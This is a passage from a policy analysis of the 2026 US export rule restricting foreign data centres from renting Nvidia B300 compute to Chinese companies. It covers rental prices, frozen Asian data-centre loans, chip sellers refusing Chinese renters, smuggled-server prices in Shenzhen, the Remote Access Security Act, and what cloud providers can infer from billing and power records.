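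Liquid Compute also supplied the only price data. Its index shows the price of renting a B300 falling 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24 (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The November price was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

The rule may have caused the drop, but those two prices aren't enough to show that it did. The same period included Nvidia's limit, Huang's resignation and continued deliveries of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which make older chips less valuable. The index may also be imprecise, because companies negotiate most rentals privately. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* says there are very few well-constructed indices of rental prices apart from SemiAnalysis' own.

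The fall probably came from operators trying to fill new capacity meant for Chinese customers. Existing Chinese tenants probably did not cause it by moving out, since their landlords still had three months to get licenses. Prices after the February 17 license deadline will be a better test. By ChinaTalk's and King's estimates, Chinese companies rented about a ninth of the world's rentable compute. If most of it returned to the market at once, rental prices could fall much further.

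### Delayed loans and the $12.58 billion figure

The reports about lenders are more specific because they name companies. Bloomberg reported on November 25 that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. It had found no canceled deals. A Chinese financial news site gives details of what appear to be the same four loans, in CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026):

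| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks |
| Aolani | $480 million | Banks asked additional questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | Funds withdrew |

Bridge's loan makes up 85 percent of the total, so the size of the freeze depends mostly on one borrower. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, also paused its plans to list its stock in the US. By December 4, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they had US export licenses before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

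Some banks may have welcomed a reason to slow their lending to Southeast Asian data centers. It had grown from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years, according to CFi.CN, and the Singaporean bank DBS was already arranging to pass on the risk of about $1 billion of loans. People in the industry told CFi.CN that the rule was forcing a reassessment of overheated projects. Part of the slowdown might eventually have happened without the rule.

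AIAIAI.FYI, citing *No Red Flags*, reports that SemiAnalysis is tracking a larger total of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis probably added up individual deals to reach such a precise number, likely using its own commercial database. But AIAIAI.FYI does not list the deals, separate delays from cancellations, or explain whether the total consists of loans, hardware orders or rental contracts. The figure is therefore best read as an estimate of business the rule has disrupted rather than business lost.

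*No Red Flags* also gives a separate figure of about $11 billion for 2026, which Nanos and colleagues draw from public trade statistics. It appears to measure suspected trade in AI servers, much of it imported directly into China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of these servers, $350,000 to $450,000, that many were AI servers. The two figures are similar in size, but that does not confirm either of them.

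SemiAnalysis has no obvious reason to exaggerate or downplay the damage. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), it supports some restrictions on China but says poorly designed ones hurt American interests.

### Refusing every Chinese renter

On November 26, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply any if some of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. As Stan notes, this was stricter than Nvidia's own limit. It was also stricter than the law. Suppose a neocloud has one data center with 10,000 B300s:

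| Standard | B300s it could rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit in early November | 4,900 |
| The November 19 rule, without a license | 222 |
| The sellers' condition in late November | 0 |

The sellers' condition also leaves out the rule's exemption for recommender systems and the possibility of getting a license. CNBC's report relies on two unnamed people, so it is unclear how many sellers took this position. The sellers may have been passing on instructions from Nvidia, which had already stated one limit orally.

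Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take back chips if a data center runs late. It declined to comment. Customer lists help to identify Chinese renters, but they also help Nvidia judge whether a neocloud has enough real demand to justify its order, and taking chips back from a late data center has nothing to do with China.

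Nvidia also plans to require location checks from neoclouds outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CSET estimates that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to detect a server moved from Johor to Shenzhen.

### Why sellers went further than the law

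A seller is better off refusing a customer when the expected penalty for serving it exceeds the profit from the sale. Sellers could easily find other buyers in late November, when new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply chain sources quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times.

An order for 1,000 B300s amounts to 125 eight-chip servers. If each server sells for $600,000 and the seller keeps 10 percent (an invented margin), its profit is $7.5 million. A 2.5 percent chance of a fine as large as Seagate's $300 million would cancel out that profit. With another buyer waiting, the seller loses nothing by refusing the order, so even a tiny risk of a fine is enough to deter it.

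A distributor or server maker could be fined, and Nvidia could also give it fewer chips in future, which would hurt a company with few other products to sell. Nvidia itself was under unusual pressure because of Huang and Megaspeed.

Refusing all Chinese renters is also simpler than counting their chips. A seller may know that a neocloud plans to rent 200 B300s to a company in Shanghai, but not that it will add 50 more a year later. If an investigator then asks what the seller knew, a contract that bans Chinese renters is easier to defend than one that allows a few.

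If chips became plentiful, refusing that order would cost the seller the full $7.5 million. The seller would probably first start accepting customers that the law allows, such as the company renting 200 chips, because a fine for supplying them is very unlikely. It would have more reason to keep refusing a neocloud that plainly intends to serve ByteDance without a license, provided BIS enforces the rule.

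Scarcity only partly explains the refusals. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 so that it could keep selling to China under earlier rules, even though its other customers were short of chips. Companies were more cautious in November 2026 partly because the US government was watching them closely, and that scrutiny may end before the shortage does.

Some data centers in Asia already have chips or floor space that they intended for Chinese customers, and it may be hard to interest American companies in a building in Johor. If nobody else wants to rent, the owners of these data centers will be the first to bear the cost of obeying the rule.

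### Prices in Shenzhen

Restricted servers were still on sale in China. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that in late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price. Ferreira writes that buying one in Shenzhen was "simply a matter of asking the right person".

The price had been rising before the rule. On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put it at $2.8 million. Downing calls the product a rack, but the price suggests an ordinary eight-chip server. The price then rose 21 percent to $3.4 million in about two and a half weeks. Some of that increase may reflect different sellers, since $3.4 million is the top of a range of asking prices. A large buyer would also probably pay less per server.

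These prices differ greatly from those in 2024, when Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States. At $3.4 million per server, each chip costs $425,000, enough to rent a B300 around the clock for almost seven years at the late-November rate. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips and turns to smugglers would therefore pay much more.

The same prices give providers an incentive to ignore the rule. A provider could charge a Chinese customer twice the market rate for three years, a total of about $378,000 per chip, and still undercut a dealer in Shenzhen. The B300s on the resale market could also end up in Shenzhen if their owners sell to the highest bidder.

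### What Chinese companies may do instead

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis predicts that Chinese developers may move training to China and run finished models abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly been training abroad and running models in China. The prediction fits the rule, which limits training more effectively than running finished models. But China restricts sending user data abroad, so foreign clusters would mainly suit customers outside China.

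Chinese companies need enough good chips to train models at home. Using Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, according to SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek still ran most of its finished models on Western hardware at the time. That account dates from before the rule, and Huawei's products have probably improved since. The rule should increase demand for them, but it will not quickly increase how many China can make. Even the weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese companies may legally buy were running short in early November, according to Downing.

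Smaller rentals could replace some of the lost capacity. INF Tech could stay within the rule by spreading its Jakarta capacity over seven unconnected data centers, but ByteDance would need 109 such data centers to replace the capacity Aolani planned for it, which is hardly realistic. For now, the sellers' refusals make even small rentals harder to find, at least for new chips.

Moving to another host country helps less than it would have before, because the threshold for Chinese customers applies everywhere abroad. A country like Japan still has one advantage because ordinary chip deliveries there need no license, so BIS receives fewer documents that might reveal a Chinese tenant. The United States is the only location the rule doesn't cover.

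## Rentals inside the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

The November 2026 rule limits the amount of compute that data centers in every foreign country can provide to Chinese companies, but it does not apply to data centers in the United States. A cloud provider in Malaysia needs a license to rent ByteDance more than 222 B300s for training AI models, while a provider in Virginia can rent it 50,000 without one.

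### Why American data centers are outside the rule

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers all involve a chip that is going to a foreign country or is already in one. Shipping a B300 from Taiwan to Virginia is an import, and if its owner then sells it to another company in Virginia, the chip hasn't left the country. Tan points out that this is true even when the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company.

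For foreign data centers, BIS treated later changes of customer as in-country transfers. It can't do the same for data centers in the United States, because an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. An American cloud provider that loses a local customer can therefore rent the same chips to Alibaba without a license.

The law therefore treats two subsidiaries of one Chinese company differently. If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary orders B300s, the supplier needs a license that BIS will normally refuse, but if its American subsidiary orders them for a data center in Texas, the sale is domestic. Rogelberg describes Chinese companies getting access to chips both by building campuses through subsidiaries and by renting from American clouds.

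Under the "deemed export" rules, giving a foreign national restricted technology or source code counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if this happens inside the United States (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). For example, showing a Chinese engineer in California the design files for a restricted chip could be a deemed export, but renting the engineer the finished chip is not, because using a chip doesn't reveal how to make it.

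American providers must also follow the older restrictions on helping certain foreign weapons and military programs. But they violate these restrictions only if they know or should know what a customer is doing, and they have little duty to find out. The Commerce Department's 2024 customer-identification proposal would have created such a duty. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026) still described cloud providers as having no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they know with the government.

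### How much Chinese companies rent in the United States

The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that American data centers supply about 13 percent of China's remote access, mostly to ByteDance. Its estimate for ByteDance is about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The range is so wide partly because outsiders cannot see the contracts. King also knows of no provider that gives the government its figures.

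| ByteDance's chips in the US | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (low estimate) | About four months |
| 60,000 (central estimate) | About three weeks |
| 200,000 (high estimate) | Under a week |

These times assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. Even the low estimate is enough for the kind of training run that the AI Diffusion Rule tried to prevent. Ten thousand B300s are 45 times what a foreign data center can provide without a license.

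Some of the chips may not be used to develop AI models. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business, as Rogelberg notes, and TikTok needs computing power to choose which videos to show. Nobody has published how ByteDance divides its American chips between TikTok and model development, so TikTok's share could be small or nearly all of them. But even if TikTok used 50,000 of the 60,000 chips, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

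Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese investment in American data center compute will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, which would cost about $3.8 billion a year to rent at the late-November price of a B300. Even 200,000 would cost less than $13 billion a year. SemiAnalysis may be counting contracts that last several years or the cost of new campuses, or the center's estimate may be too low.

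### What the Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to regulate the use of a chip as well as its movement. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the bill would add remote access to that law as a fourth kind of controlled activity. The text passed by the House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access by these conditions:

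- A foreign person uses a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, to reach an item under American jurisdiction.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The item can be anywhere, so the definition would cover an engineer in Beijing who uses a B300 in Virginia.

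The Act would not ban anything by itself. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and customers need a license and how it will review applications, as Latham & Watkins explain. BIS could, for example, apply the 12 million TPP threshold to American data centers. The Commerce Department would have to keep one committee in each chamber of Congress informed about planned regulations, but it would not need the committees' approval.

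The definition fits renting better than owning. American export law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, even if its parent is Chinese. If ByteDance's American subsidiary bought its own chips and its American employees in California ran the training, BIS might struggle to identify any access by a foreign person, although it would have a good case if engineers in Beijing logged in.

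Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The table relies on the comparison in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
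| Which items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Any access over a network | Infrastructure-as-a-service only |

IAPS considers the Senate's list of services too short. A Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model would be covered, but it could switch to a managed service, which isn't on the list. In a managed service, the provider sets up the machines and the customer supplies the data and training instructions. The brief recommends adding managed services to the list.

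The House text has the opposite problem, because it appears to cover finished software, which would let BIS decide which foreigners can use American AI models. The commerce secretary has already told Anthropic in a letter that it needs a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or transfer them to foreign nationals. The letter was based on rules about military intelligence, and it is unclear whether those rules cover people who use a model online without receiving a copy, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the Act to define what BIS may and may not do in such cases.

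### Its progress through Congress

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and on January 12, 2026, the House passed it 369 to 22.

The short debate before the vote, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), suggests that some supporters thought the bill was narrower than it was. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That definition matches the Senate's text, not the text the House was voting on. Representative Gabe Amo said the bill "demands that the administration act", but it only permits the administration to act.

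The Senate version went to the Banking Committee. On July 30, when it was still waiting for a vote, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a "meaningful chance" of becoming law and mentioned the annual defense bill as one way to pass it. Negotiators released the defense bill on December 8, and news summaries of it list three other measures on chip exports, but not this one. Unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the Remote Access Security Act will lapse.

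The Senate would probably be receptive. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on November 24 that many Republicans expected a bill tightening chip controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Cotton complained the same day about China getting chips through "both smuggling and remote access". But much of this interest came from anger at Nvidia after the Megaspeed scandal, and that anger may fade before a new bill reaches a vote.

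### Whether Chinese customers will move to American clouds

In May 2026, Tan argued for dealing with rentals abroad and in the United States together, because restricting only those abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. Six months later, BIS restricted only rentals abroad. Based on the Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures, if a fifth of those rentals moved to American data centers, Chinese rentals in the United States would more than double.

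Several things could prevent the move. American data centers have few spare chips during a shortage, and a hyperscaler would invite trouble in Congress by signing a large Chinese customer now. Chinese companies also have reason to hesitate, because they would be putting their most valuable work where American agencies can reach it most easily, and the Act could cut them off later.

But Konstantin Pilz, who founded the center, told Rogelberg that American data centers are a predictable way to get access to the chips. A company that loses its cluster in Johor may prefer a risky contract in Virginia to a smuggled server at five times the price. There is no public evidence yet of a large move to American data centers, but it would be early to expect any because foreign providers have until February 17 to get licenses.

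### Visibility and leverage

The best argument against restricting American rentals is that they may help US intelligence agencies follow Chinese AI development. For instance, an agency could use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to learn from an American provider how many chips ByteDance was using, and perhaps what it was training. This would be much harder to learn from a data center in Shanghai.

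Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question, and outsiders can't answer it because agencies don't publish what they collect. But Chinese companies know about the surveillance law and probably rent in third countries to avoid it, which weakens the argument. They therefore probably use chips in the United States for the work they least mind exposing, such as recommending videos.

CNAS makes a related objection, that the government currently lacks visibility into what happens on commercial clouds. Even with legal power to demand records about a known target, the government may not know which customers to ask about. Regular reporting by providers would help identify them, and the government could require it without banning Chinese renters.

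The other supposed benefit is the leverage of being able to cut customers off, but Tan describes how restrictions could also create leverage. If Chinese companies cannot rent the best chips, permission to buy slightly weaker ones becomes worth more to them. BIS could also use its authority under the Act as a threat in negotiations without writing a regulation.

Renting to Chinese companies also strengthens them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, compares two policies. In one, President Trump steers Chinese rentals through American hyperscalers. In the other, the government strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200s for China. The table gives the compute installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

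| Policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American hyperscalers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls gain the United States much more if Chinese chip makers struggle than if they succeed, and opponents of controls believe that strictness would make them succeed. The strict scenario also combines three policies, so the Act doesn't account for the whole difference. And a ratio of compute leaves out what American agencies might learn from Chinese customers, which supporters of renting count as a benefit.

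A license could preserve some visibility with less downside. If BIS had authority over remote access, it could let ByteDance rent a limited number of chips in Virginia on condition that the provider reports how ByteDance uses them.

### Customer checks and the risk of losing foreign customers

Opponents also argue that customer checks would be expensive and easy to evade. BIS is already short of staff, so providers would do most of the checking. According to Tan, a customer can deceive them by renting through a shell company that hides its owner, disguising its location with a virtual private network, or dividing its work among several clouds.

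Checking every customer may cost too much, but providers can afford to check the largest. Renting 5,000 B300s for a year costs about $315 million at the late-November price. A provider can thoroughly investigate anyone who spends that much, as a bank would before lending the same amount. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits once a renter passes a compute threshold.

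Hidden ownership is harder to overcome. Tencent reached its chips in Osaka through NauNau Japan, and an American shell company could serve the same purpose. Heavier penalties would give providers a stronger reason to find out who is behind such a company, though even an honest investigation can miss a well-hidden owner. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes proposals in Congress that would raise civil penalties for export violations to as much as four times the value of the transaction. On the $315 million contract, the penalty would be at most $1.26 billion.

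Broad authority could also drive away customers who have nothing to do with China. Under the House text, BIS could regulate a German hospital's use of an American cloud. The agency probably wouldn't, but the hospital has to plan years ahead, and the order to Anthropic has shown how suddenly access can end. Some analysts fear that such customers would turn to Chinese technology. Tan notes that Chinese companies currently have few AI chips to export, so for now the hospital would more likely choose a European cloud with Nvidia chips. American cloud companies would then lose business, though not to Huawei. The Senate version largely avoids the problem because it applies only to users from four countries.

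### What a provider can see without reading a customer's data

A provider can learn much about a customer's work from the records it needs to run its business. Billing records are the most reliable. If a customer rents 1,000 B200s for 90 days, the chips can do at most about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, even running at full 8-bit speed the whole time. The provider can therefore be certain that nobody trained a model using 10²⁶ operations on those chips alone.

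Network traffic and power use give clues about whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate briefly, exchange results and repeat, often for weeks. The provider sees heavy, regular traffic between servers, steady power use and periodic saves of a very large file, which is a copy of the unfinished model. Chips that run a finished chatbot work in smaller groups, exchange less data with other groups and are busiest when users are awake.

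| What the provider sees | What it indicates | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most operations the customer can have done | Very reliable, but only for that provider's chips |
| Traffic between servers and power use | Training or running a finished model | Good for large, steady jobs; poor for mixed ones |
| Internet addresses used to log in | Where the users are | Easy to disguise |
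| Payment and company records | Who the customer is | Depends on how well the owner is hidden |

Even when a customer uses confidential computing, the provider can see how many chips are in use, how much power they draw and roughly how much data they exchange.

Jobs that mix training with generating answers are becoming more of a problem. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, so it has to produce many answers during training. To the provider, this can look partly like training and partly like a working chatbot. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding useless traffic or interrupting the work, though it would have to pay for the wasted chip time.

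None of these records reliably shows what a model is for. According to Latham & Watkins, one example of dangerous remote access in the Senate bill is training AI models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. A provider could hardly recognize such a model from the amount of electricity used.

A provider also cannot see what a customer is doing on another provider's chips, so someone has to combine their records. Providers could start doing so voluntarily under the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar. It would allow them to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears legal trouble, though it would do little about one that would rather keep a $315 million contract.
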